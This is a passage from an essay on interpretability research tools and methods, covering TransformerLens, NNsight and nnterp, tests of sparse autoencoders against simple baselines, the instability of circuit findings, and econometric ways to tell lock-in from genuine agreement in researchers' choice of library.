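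It is hard to infer a researcher's opinion from either choice. Someone who turns on compatibility mode may know that the analysis needs folded weights, or may just want an old notebook to keep producing the same numbers. Someone who accepts the unprocessed weights may have considered the alternative or never heard of it. The maintainers' opinion is easier to infer from their own decision. In Arthur's model nobody can move a whole community at once, but a library's maintainers can change the default for all new code with one release. Lock-in is therefore a weaker explanation for defaults than for libraries. For the same reason, a field can drop a default without its members agreeing that anything was wrong with it.

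### Three libraries on one base

TransformerLens now runs the same Hugging Face code as NNsight and nnterp. This brings its activations closer to those of the original model but makes agreement between the three libraries less informative. When TransformerLens ran its own version of a model, a match with NNsight meant that two separately written programs had produced the same numbers. Now all three could return the same wrong number if Hugging Face's version contains an error.

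As a hypothetical example, suppose Hugging Face's version of a model is wrong 2% of the time and a separately written version is wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, both versions are wrong in only 1 of 1,000 cases, and they would rarely be wrong in the same way. Three libraries that share Hugging Face's version are all wrong in the same 2% of cases. Comparing them can reveal only mistakes in the code that each library adds.

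TransformerLens's checks have the same limit. Developers run every new adapter against the corresponding Hugging Face model. If the numbers differ, TransformerLens's *Debugging Numerical Divergence* has them compare the two models step by step to find the first step that disagrees, which locates the bug. This procedure treats Hugging Face's output as correct, so it can't find errors in that output. To find those errors, a researcher would need a version written by someone else, such as the code of the company that trained the model.

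Dumas reports silent errors after version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library, when Llama and Qwen layers stopped packaging their activations. These errors show how a change in the shared base can spread. For example, a script might add a vector to the first item of the package to change the model's behavior on 32 prompts at once. Before the update, the first item was the activation for all 32 prompts. Afterwards, it was the activation for the first prompt only. The script would still run without an error, but it would leave the other 31 prompts unchanged. The average effect would then look about one thirty-second of its real size, and a researcher could easily conclude that the vector does almost nothing.

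The old TransformerLens would have avoided this problem because it ran its own code. People who used nnterp's standard functions did avoid it, since those functions handle both forms and check the shape of each layer's output when the model loads. Libraries built on the same base can therefore differ in how well they protect their users.

A shape check wouldn't catch every change. In a Hugging Face forum post, *Inconsistent GPT2Model results between transformers versions*, a user describes getting different outputs from the same GPT-2 model on the same input after an upgrade. An earlier upgrade had changed the default method of computing attention, but this time the user had explicitly requested the old method and still saw a difference. The user thought only the masked positions, which usually contain padding, had changed, so the difference may have been harmless for most research. The report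 is unresolved and comes from one person, but the affected outputs would have passed a shape check.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

The second case was a direct test of a method, the SAE. An SAE's encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. Training penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation and the number of features in use. It doesn't use a list of concepts, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature stands for, often by having a language model label it.

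*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on 500 concepts, in two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a collection Google DeepMind had released. The paper tested the methods on detecting whether a passage contained a concept and on steering, which means changing a model's activations so that it brings the concept into its answers.

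For most of the rival methods, the researchers generated 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. One of these methods, difference in means, subtracts the average activation of the examples without the concept from the average of those with it. The detection score is the chance that a passage with the concept gets a higher value than one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer separate marks of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, so a low mark reduces it more than it would an ordinary average. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the overall score zero.

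| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

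The SAEs did worse than difference in means on both detection and steering, though the gap was smaller on steering, where both methods did badly. Even with the training examples to help choose a feature, the SAEs were hardly better at detection than a program that counts words.

Wu and colleagues caution that the labels partly explain the poor result, because the automatic process that generated them tends to describe single words and miss broader ideas. When they used training examples instead of labels to choose the feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so a suitable feature often existed under the wrong label. But steering did not improve. Either the features steer poorly, or the feature that best detects a concept is often a bad choice for producing it.

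In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task on which they expected SAEs to have an advantage. The task was to detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks (text that tricks a model into complying). A linear probe uses all the numbers in an activation, so it might learn accidental patterns in its training data. The researchers reasoned that a probe restricted to a few SAE features should learn the concept of harm itself and so work better on new jailbreaks.

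They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that the probes had not seen. They also made some harmful-looking requests innocent, for example by asking the model only to repeat the text in capital letters. The linear probe scored 0.999 on this new material, on the same scale as the detection scores above. Probes that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. Probes that used about 20 features fitted the training examples well but did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new material, where the team had predicted they would do better. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

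Another test helps explain the result. The team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. These probes scored only about 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations when tested on familiar material, but 0.048 lower on new material. The SAE had lost some of the information the probes needed to generalize. Smith and colleagues add that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would perform poorly.

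The SAEs did help the team find flaws in the data. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless requests. The team removed this and similar clues before the main comparison. This also improved the linear probe's training data, so the comparison somewhat understates what the SAEs contributed.

Most other tests gave similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs even at spotting such accidental patterns. The team recalls in a blog post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, that promising early results kept disappearing once it found a strong baseline, although "we really wanted SAEs to win". Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research also found linear probes better at detecting deception,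 but that a team studying biology-related misuse found a slight advantage for SAEs.

This evidence is fairly varied, but the studies share some researchers and SAEs. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both probing studies. *AxBench* came from a separate group at Stanford and tested different tasks, but it used the same Gemma Scope SAEs that Smith and colleagues started from, so a weakness in those SAEs could have affected both studies. Smith and colleagues partly addressed this by also training new SAEs from scratch on conversations, and these didn't match the linear probe either.

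A later test raised doubts about the earlier successes. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built SAEs in which they fixed either the directions of the features or their patterns of activity at random values. An SAE that has learned something real should clearly beat these. The scores were close:

| Measure | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
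|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features are | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing behavior by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Like the scans of resting brains, the random versions should yield little or nothing on a good measure. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures can't confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The SAEs may still have learned some, but their earlier high scores were weak evidence of it.

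### A reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, investigated the suspicion that SAEs had performed poorly because of bad labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured how much of each post it was active on and looked for the tag that best matched this pattern. They removed rare tags, as well as features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

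They then steered Gemma-2-9B with these features and scored the answers as *AxBench* had. On several forums, the SAEs came close to LoRA's original benchmark score of about 0.6 for this model, while the original SAEs had scored below 0.2. Prompting still did better. The improvement also appeared in a layer and on forums that Jørgensen and Hansen had not used to tune their procedure, so tuning probably doesn't fully explain it.

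The comparison with LoRA is less convincing. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original paper, which tested a different and probably harder set of concepts. Prompting improved when they switched to the simpler Stack Exchange topics, and LoRA might have improved too. They also tested the features that best matched a topic, whereas *AxBench* fixed its list of concepts in advance. Their result shows that some SAE features steer well if someone finds and labels them properly, but not how likely such a feature is to exist for the particular concept a user has in mind.

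The original paper had invited this kind of test by suggesting that better labels might raise the SAEs' scores. The exchange stayed friendly. Christopher Potts, one of the *AxBench* researchers, answered with a song, *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), that makes fun of SAEs in one verse and of causal methods like his own group's in another.

### SAE research after the negative results

In response to their findings, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they would give basic SAE research a lower priority, and speculated that the field had put too much into it. They had invested heavily in SAEs themselves, having released Gemma Scope. The team also included Nanda, who created TransformerLens, and Callum McDougall, who wrote the ARENA course. These researchers had more reason than most to stay with SAEs but still published results against them, so past investment does not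 always lock researchers into a method.

They describe their own experiment as disheartening but not enough by itself to change their direction, and they also gave weight to other teams' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They seem to have judged the method on varied evidence. It is harder to know why others followed, if they did. Someone who dropped SAEs in 2025 may have read the experiments, or may have heard that a leading team was moving on.

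Many researchers kept using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced a new variety of SAE in June and described SAEs as a valuable tool. The download rate of SAELens more than quadrupled in the year after April 2025, though frequent releases and automated copying probably account for part of the increase.

Some of the new work responded to the criticism. Smith and colleagues had singled out Matryoshka SAEs, a modified design, as a recent hopeful sign. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features that belongs to the same organization as SAELens, listed them among SAELens's additions in January 2026. In April, Neuronpedia reported that SAELens had added a benchmark with 16,000 artificial features. Because these features are known in advance, users can check whether an SAE recovers them. There is no such list of true features for real language models,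 which was one of Smith and colleagues' main complaints. Success on artificial data doesn't guarantee success on a real model.

Researchers also continued to question the method and its tests. *SAEBench*, which compared more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, had already found that gains on the usual indirect measures don't reliably lead to better practical performance. Later papers include *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), on diagnosing and repairing one common type of SAE, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), on whether SAEs that work equally well also contain the same features. All of these would make SAEs look more popular if popularity were measured by counting papers about them.

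Researchers' attention has partly moved away from SAEs. The post list of Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* still mentions new SAEs in May and June 2026, but the headlines from those months are about natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, and a tool for viewing attention heads. The July and October posts feature another new tool, the Jacobian lens. SAEs seem to be losing their central place, though researchers don't appear to have abandoned them.

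Lock-in could explain why so many researchers kept using SAEs. They already had trained SAEs, knew SAELens, and could browse millions of labeled features on a website. But they also had a sensible scientific reason to continue. In detecting harmful requests and steering toward a named concept, researchers already know what to look for and can collect the examples that a linear probe needs. SAEs can also find things nobody thought to look for, such as the question marks in Google DeepMind's data, and Smith and colleagues still recommended them for exploring mysterious failures. Researchers who use SAEs for that purpose can accept every negative result from 2025 and keep using them.

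Switching methods was also easy. A linear probe takes a few lines of code and reads the same activations as an SAE, so a researcher could switch without leaving TransformerLens or NNsight. Switching was much harder for a student halfway through a thesis on SAEs. A large company's team had several other projects to move to, so its decision is weak evidence of what that student would do.

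## Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Someone who keeps using a library may have judged it correct, may be following other people, or may find it too much trouble to switch. Market share, GitHub stars, downloads and citations don't distinguish these explanations, because all three predict that the field's standard library will lead on every measure. The shape of the library's growth doesn't distinguish them either, because new users would attract more users whether people need compatible notebooks, copy each other, or hear about a good test result from early users.

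Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, describe the same difficulty with best-selling books. Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book, which might suggest that its success was partly luck. A fan can reply that the publishers failed to see that the book had what readers wanted, and the sales figures fit both accounts.

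### Four terms in one choice

A simple equation shows what the counts leave out. Let U be the value that a researcher expects from a library:

U = αQ + βN − C + ε

- Q is how correct the researcher judges the library to be, and α is the weight they give to correctness.
- N is the number of other users, and β is the value of one more.
- C is the cost of switching to the library, which is zero for the one they already use.
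- ε is chance, such as which tutorial they happened to find first.

The researcher picks the library with the highest U. If epistemic agreement explains the common standard, most of that library's lead in U comes from αQ, whereas if convenience explains it, most of the lead comes from βN and C.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that library A has 900 users, library B has 100, and a newcomer values A 4 points above B. The newcomer may judge A to be one grade more correct, with α = 4 points per grade and β = 0. Or they may judge the two equally correct, with β = 0.005 points per user, since 800 extra users × 0.005 = 4. Both versions predict the same choice. More data of this kind may not help, because correctness (Q) and number of users (N) tend to rise together, as an accurate library attracts users and those users find its bugs.

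Copying adds another complication. If people take popularity as a sign of quality, their Q rises with N. Write Q = E + κN, where E is a researcher's own evidence and κ is how much each additional user improves their opinion. The equation becomes

U = αE + (ακ + β)N − C + ε.

Even if we knew exactly how choices respond to N, we could estimate only the sum ακ + β, not the separate contributions of copying (ακ) and a network effect (β). Salganik and Watts say that the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

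### Why behavior alone can't separate them

The economist Charles Manski calls this kind of difficulty the reflection problem. In his lecture *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. Someone who knew nothing about optics could watch for years without learning whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both.

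Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, works out when data on behavior can help. His model can be applied to laboratories with invented numbers. Suppose laboratories that study small models use library A 60 percentage points more often than laboratories that study large ones. Let γ be the direct effect of studying small models on a person's chance of using A. Let each extra point in the laboratory's average raise that chance by b points. Then

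60 = γ + 60b.

This holds if γ is 60 and b is 0, so that colleagues have no influence. It also holds if γ is 30 and b is 0.5, or if γ is 6 and b is 0.9. As long as everyone in a laboratory studies models of the same size, researchers cannot tell which pair of values is right, however many laboratories they include.

People whose needs differ from their colleagues' can help tell the explanations apart. Someone who studies large models in a small-model laboratory would be 60, 30 or 6 points less likely than the others there to use A, depending on which explanation is right. But if every laboratory had the same mix of people, the laboratories' averages wouldn't differ, and the data again couldn't distinguish the explanations. The data are useful only when people's needs partly, but not fully, match their group's.

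The analyst also has to know whose behavior each person follows. It might be that of their laboratory, their year of a course or a Slack group, and Manski shows that the analyst can't tell which from data on choices. He adds that people can't respond to behavior they never see. Colleagues in a laboratory also share a supervisor and a server, which could make them choose alike even if they don't influence each other. Manski concludes that some of the evidence has to come from experiments and from people's own accounts of their choices. Surveys like Joppa's are therefore useful, although people may give respectable reasons for a choice they made out of habit.

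Switching costs raise a similar problem. People who used a library for their last project are likely to use it again, either because they gained scripts and skills from it or because they preferred it all along. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, explains the difference with urns from which people repeatedly draw a red or black ball and put it back. If each person's urn holds a different, fixed mix, someone who drew red before is more likely than others to draw red again. The same is true if everyone starts with the same mix and each red draw adds more red balls, but in that case the earlier draw changes the odds of later ones, as habit would.

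Suppose half of all researchers use library A for 90% of their projects and the other half use it for 10%, and their previous choices have no effect on their next ones. Of those who used A last time, 82% will use it next time. A field of identical researchers who repeat their last choice 82% of the time would give the same figure. Data on three consecutive projects can distinguish the two cases. Among people who used library B and then A, 50% will choose A again if fixed tastes are the cause, and 82% will if habit is.

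Yearly market shares don't show the order in which each researcher chose libraries, so someone would have to follow individual researchers from project to project. Even then, repeated choices might not indicate lock-in, because researchers' preferences can change over time. A researcher who gradually moves from small models to large ones will tend to repeat recent choices without being locked in by any of them.

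Heckman found that past work affected later work among married women past their childbearing years, but that methods that handled differences between women badly greatly overstated this effect. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi raise the same doubt about shoppers who seem loyal to a brand in *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia*. In *Unobserved Heterogeneity, State Dependence, and Health Plan Choices*, Pakes, Porter and colleagues studied how people on a health insurance exchange responded when the plans changed, and inferred much smaller switching costs than standard methods do. If library users are similar, counting the people who stay will exaggerate lock-in, and observing how they respond to changes will give a better estimate.

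### When a course changes its library

An event helps tell the explanations apart if it changes one term of the equation and barely affects the others. For example, if a course switches libraries, the new one becomes easier for its students to use but no more accurate.

ARENA has already taken a small step of this kind. Its exercises on function vectors were also meant to introduce NNsight, according to *How ARENA course material gets made*, a post by one of the course's developers. (A function vector is an activation that makes a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms, when copied into another run.) Suppose the course went further and taught everything with NNsight.

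If ARENA switched its course from TransformerLens to NNsight, the convenience explanation predicts that new graduates would use NNsight, most earlier graduates would stay with TransformerLens, and the gap would last for years. Copying predicts that some people who never took the course would also switch, taking ARENA's decision as a sign of quality. Fewer of them should switch if ARENA announced that it had changed libraries only to save money on computing, but graduates would still use the library they had learned. Epistemic agreement predicts that the gap between old and new graduates would close as both groups gained experience and compared the libraries.

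Public code could show how much a change to a course affects which library its graduates use. Suppose the share of graduates who use TransformerLens in their first project falls from 80% to 30% after the change, while the share among newcomers who didn't take the course falls from 70% to 60%. The change would then account for about 40 points of the 50-point drop. A second count two years later would show whether the gap between the two groups had closed.

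A course usually has a reason for changing its library, though, and a better library could cause both the change and the graduates' choices. ARENA's function vector exercises show how this can happen. The developer started from a demonstration notebook by the NNsight team and worked with some of the researchers who discovered function vectors. One of those researchers, David Bau, had also worked on NNsight. The exercises introduced the topic and the library together, so graduates who later used NNsight for similar work might have had a good technical reason.

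### When someone publishes a fault

When someone publishes a fault in a library, researchers judge the library less correct, but their existing notebooks still depend on it. A benchmark that favors a rival has a similar effect. The tests that found SAEs worse than simple baselines are an example of this kind of evidence, though they concerned a method rather than a library.

If researchers use a library because they have judged it correct, then when a fault is found in it, those whose work is affected should respond most, by rerunning their results and then changing the setting, adding a check or leaving. People whose work isn't affected should mostly carry on. If researchers stay because the library is convenient, most will make the smallest repair that gets their code running again, and those who leave will mostly be people with little code to rewrite. If they are copying others, few will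 respond at first, but many will once a well-known laboratory does, including people the fault never affected.

The Hugging Face update that Dumas describes allows a natural comparison, because it affected scripts for Llama and Qwen models but not scripts for models whose layers stayed the same. An analyst could take projects that used NNsight before the update and compare what the owners of affected and unaffected scripts did in the next six months. If only the owners of affected scripts reran experiments, that would be good evidence that they were judging their results.

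When a fault is found in a library, a user's decision to stay is harder to interpret than a decision to leave. If the developers fix the fault in a day, a careful user has no reason to leave. Some users may never have heard of the fault, and others may know that the rival library has the same one. In public code, an abandoned project also looks like one whose owner decided to stay. It is therefore better to measure whether people reran the affected results than whether they left.

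### When an adapter makes switching cheaper

An adapter lowers C, and Dumas's nnterp is partly an adapter because its uniform names work alongside the original NNsight names. A program that converted TransformerLens notebooks would lower C further.

If switching costs keep people on a library, they should switch soon after a good tool for converting their scripts becomes available. Experienced users with many scripts should respond most, and newcomers, who have nothing to convert, hardly at all. If network effects matter more, a converter will change little unless colleagues can also run the converted scripts. If people are copying prominent users, few will switch until those users do. Researchers who chose their library because they judged it more accurate should stay, because easier switching gives them no new reason to doubt it.

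Researchers could compare the lists of required packages in public projects before and after the adapter appears, along with how much old code each owner had. These records can be hard to interpret. For example, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) built CircuitKIT, presented in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, on version 2 of TransformerLens. They had checked it against release 2.18 and planned to support version 3 soon. The effort of switching may explain the delay, but waiting a few months before adopting a major new version is also ordinary caution.

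An adapter can also change how correct researchers judge a library to be. When nnterp loads a model, it checks that attention weights sum to 1 and that interventions change the output. Someone who moves to nnterp may want those checks more than the easier names. The spread of coding assistants also lowers switching costs for everyone, so it is harder to attribute switching to any one adapter.

### What users choose, change and check

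Some tests don't require waiting for an event. One is to ask people who know two libraries well which they would use for a new project with no old code and no collaborators. This sets C close to zero and removes most of the network effect. Comparing newcomers with experts is less revealing. If both groups choose the same library 90% of the time, the result fits every explanation, because the experts may have old code and the newcomers may be copying them.

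If experts who know two libraries still choose the standard one for tasks it suits, and the other for tasks it doesn't, that points to judgment. If they prefer a rival for work that newcomers do with the standard library, convenience or copying probably explains the newcomers' choice. *reward-lens* is a reasoned departure of this sort, since it was deliberately not built on TransformerLens. But such experts are unusual, and many probably learned the second library because the first had disappointed them.

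Choices about defaults are easier to observe, because a user who overrides a default has to do so in the code. In TransformerLens 3, a project that makes the compatibility call without further settings might want the old activation names, the processed weights or both. According to TransformerLens, adding `no_processing=True` keeps the old names and leaves the weights unprocessed. A user who adds that setting has probably noticed the difference.

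The documentation also gives a reason for each setting, so an analyst can check whether people's choices match their needs. If 70% of projects that use direct logit attribution process the weights, and so do 70% of projects that only compare predictions with Hugging Face's, then the choice of setting is unrelated to the analysis. Figures of 90% and 10% would look much more like judgment. But people could produce the same pattern by copying if each analysis had a good tutorial and everyone followed the right one. Asking a sample of users to explain their setting would help distinguish copying from judgment, as would checking whether many projects contain identical blocks of code.

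Another sign is whether users validate what the library returns. An analyst could count the projects that compare the library's activations with the original model's, run a method on a random network or repeat a result with a different technique. This measure will get less useful as libraries automate the checks. For example, nnterp runs tests when it loads a model, even for users who don't know the tests exist.

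A planted error would be a stronger test. Volunteers could agree to use a library that might contain a fault, and half of them would receive a copy that returned activations from the wrong layer. If researchers routinely judge their tools, most of that half should notice the error before reporting a result. The study would overstate how often researchers catch errors in daily work, because volunteers warned of a possible fault will be more suspicious than usual.

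### Whether findings survive a different implementation

Two laboratories that use the same library and settings can reproduce each other's results without finding out whether the results depend on those settings. Research on circuits shows how large this dependence can be. A circuit is a set of components and connections that is supposed to produce one behavior of a model. The best-known circuit includes the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small.

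To test a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behavior remains. For the name-mover circuit, they measure how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one, with and without the ablation. A result of 100% means this margin is the same for the circuit alone as for the full model, and a negative result means the circuit scores the wrong name higher. The original study reported 87%.

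In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Joseph Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with other reasonable choices. They ablated connections instead of whole components, replaced activations with those from another prompt instead of an average, or ablated every token position instead of selected ones. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero. The version closest to the original hypothesis had a median well over 100%. Seven earlier works they reviewed had each used a different combination.

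Even the order of averaging and dividing changes the result. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 points higher than the wrong one on one prompt and 1 point higher on another, while the circuit scores it 2 points higher on both. Averaging first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives (50% + 200%)/2, or 125%. If a library uses one of these methods, its users may all report similar scores without having chosen between them.

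This dependence doesn't have to come from a mistake, because two tests can both be correct and measure different things. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny model compiled from a known program that calculates what fraction of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection in the model carries only each token's position. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, because both inputs have the same positions, so the connection seems unnecessary. Replacing the activation with zeros removes the position information and breaks the model.

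Similar problems affect methods that search for circuits automatically. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured the overlap between circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.56 when the researchers resampled the same prompts and repeated the search, and about 0.8 when they drew a new set of prompts or paraphrased the old ones.

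Changing the method's settings could have a much larger effect. In a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct must name a year later than a given one, the method found 28 connections with one group of settings and 10 with another. The two circuits shared only 3 of the 35 distinct connections, an overlap of 0.086. Yet they matched the full model almost equally well, giving a different answer on 19% and 20% of inputs, so a user who saw only one result would have had no reason to doubt it.

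Some of the other instability is less surprising because the circuits were poor explanations to begin with. On the name-mover task, the same model's circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs. Part of the variation also comes from the model itself, since the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small still varied a good deal from prompt to prompt when Méloux and colleagues measured it exactly. The fast approximation most researchers use made the variation larger.

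Seemingly minor details can also change the results. ACDC, a popular search method, works backward from the last layer, removing connections that have little effect. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that changing only the order in which ACDC visits the attention heads within a layer produced substantially different circuits. Changing only the names in the prompts altered the results of a faster method. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes the same sensitivity when researchers swap their examples for equivalent ones.

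Low overlap doesn't prove that a circuit is wrong. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that several circuits can be valid explanations of one task. Reports also differ on how unstable the methods are. Seth and colleagues describe circuits from the fast methods as highly stable across resampled data. The difference may arise because Seth and colleagues score whole components or neurons, while Méloux and colleagues compare individual connections. If so, a claim about which heads matter may deserve more trust than a claim about how they connect.

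One response is to report only results that appear under many settings. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) varied the thresholds for discarding weak connections. Circuits from nine combinations of thresholds overlapped by only about 0.33 to 0.35 on average, so Parekh kept a core of connections that appeared in all nine. In a patching test on 20 prompts, the components in such a core moved the model's answer 57% as far as all the candidates together, compared with 20% for the same number of random ones. But all nine circuits came from a single set of calculated effects, so an error in that calculation would carry through to all nine.

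A stronger test would repeat each of, say, 50 published findings twice. The first repeat would keep the method but use separately written software, so a failure would point to the software. Switching between TransformerLens 3 and NNsight wouldn't be enough, because both run Hugging Face's code. The second repeat would keep the software but use a different ablation, and a failure there would show that the conclusion depends on the method.

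The repeats would show which findings are sound, but not why researchers had believed them, since a library nobody checked may still be correct. To learn why, the analyst would have to look at what happened next. If researchers judge results on evidence, findings that fail should lose support, and researchers should already have been running such repeats on the findings they rely on. If convenience or copying dominates, citations should depend much less on whether a finding survived. Seth and colleagues note that each research group's software tends to fix its own type of ablation, which makes results hard to compare. Until such repeats are easier to run, their rarity is only weak evidence that researchers are indifferent to whether findings hold up.

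### A randomized trial of tutorials

A trial could vary several factors separately, using parallel groups as Salganik and Watts did. A course would teach the same exercises to separate groups of students, randomly assigning each group to library A or library B. Students would then learn the basics of the other library and pick one of the two for a new project.

Before choosing a library, half of the groups would see how many people use each one. Half, assigned independently, would see a report on how accurately each library reproduces the original models' activations. The effect of the library students had learned on their choice would measure convenience, and the effect of the report would show whether they respond to evidence. The user counts could matter because students copy others or because they want help and compatible code. The course could separate these reasons by telling some groups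 that they will work alone and share nothing. Any effect of the counts in those groups would probably come from copying.

If 80% of students taught A choose A, compared with 60% of those taught B, about 80 students on each side would usually be enough to detect the difference. The study would need more because students in a group influence each other. The result would also apply more to beginners than to researchers with years of old code. Salganik and Watts repeated the Music Lab experiment with 2,930 people whose backgrounds and tastes were quite different from those of the first participants, and got similar results. That is mildly encouraging, although the participants were choosing songs rather than research tools.

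### What each explanation predicts

| Observation | Convenience | Copying | Epistemic agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the field uses one library | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A course changes its library | Graduates follow, and the gap lasts | Some outsiders follow too | The gap closes as users compare libraries |
| Someone publishes a fault | Small repairs, few departures | A rush after a leading group moves | Affected users rerun their work |
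| An adapter appears | Experienced users leave if a rival suits them better | Little change until leaders move | Little change |
| Experts start afresh | Their choices may differ from newcomers' | They follow other experts | Their choices depend on the task |
| Defaults | Users keep them | Users copy others' settings | Settings fit the analysis, and users can say why |
| Validation | Rare | Rare, except among the first users | Common, especially for important results |
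| A finding fails in another implementation | Little effect on its use | Support falls if leaders drop it | Support falls |
| Tutorial trial | The library taught matters most | User counts matter even to people working alone | The accuracy report matters most |

### How much one observation should change a reader's mind

Readers can compare these observations using Bayes' rule. For each observation, they divide its probability if lock-in is the explanation by its probability if agreement is. They then multiply their prior odds of lock-in versus agreement by this likelihood ratio.

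Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks a library's position is equally likely to rest mainly on epistemic agreement or mainly on convenience and copying. The reader then learns that 90% of the field uses the library. They think a share that large had a 55% chance of occurring if the main cause was agreement and a 50% chance if it was convenience and copying. The ratio of these chances is 1.1, which raises the probability of agreement from 50% to only about 52%.

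Someone then publishes a fault, and within six months most of the affected users leave while the others stay. The reader would have given this outcome a 60% chance under agreement and a 15% chance otherwise, a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds of agreement rise from 1.1 to 4.4, and the probability rises to 81%. If the affected users had stayed, the ratio would have been 0.40/0.85, or 0.47, and the probability would have fallen to 34%.

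The 15% combines two explanations, convenience and copying. It could come from a 5% chance under convenience and a 40% chance under copying, if convenience had seemed two and a half times as likely as copying beforehand. The departures would then count 12 to 1 against convenience but only 1.5 to 1 against copying. Ruling out copying would require knowing whether people left before or after a famous laboratory did, and whether they could explain how the fault had affected their own results.

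### Mixed motives and sensible convenience

Most fields probably contain all three processes, so it is more useful to ask how large each term is. In the equation, α/β is the number of additional users that would make up for losing one grade of correctness. If α is 2 and β is 0.01, a researcher would accept a library one grade worse to gain 200 fellow users, but not to gain 100.

Many researchers might require a minimum level of accuracy and choose the most convenient library that meets it. They would leave after a serious fault, but stay if a benchmark showed that a rival was slightly more accurate. Leaving after a serious fault would therefore show that they require some accuracy, but not that they had chosen the most accurate library. Testing their responses to both small and large faults would show where the minimum lies.

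A field can also have a few people who check the library and many who follow them. If the followers leave soon after the checkers, the library's total use will respond to evidence almost as if everyone had judged the library themselves. The field then depends on those few people continuing to check. Applying Boaz Miller's conditions for a knowledge-based consensus would mean examining those people and how varied their tests are.

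One could object that this treats convenience as a failing. If two libraries return the same activations, a researcher should choose the one with better tutorials and more helpful colleagues. Convenience can even make research more accurate, because people who write less of their own code have fewer chances to make mistakes. A shared ablation setting also makes results comparable, though a misleading one will mislead everyone in the same way.

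This objection is right about the individual user. A researcher who runs ten prompts through two libraries, gets the same numbers and picks the easier one has chosen well. Someone who picks the same library without checking may get the same results, but their choice gives other people no evidence that those results are right. It is therefore useful for a paper's readers to know whether the researchers compared the library's output with the original model's, and whether the main finding held up under another ablation. Readers don't need to know whether the researchers chose the library for convenience.
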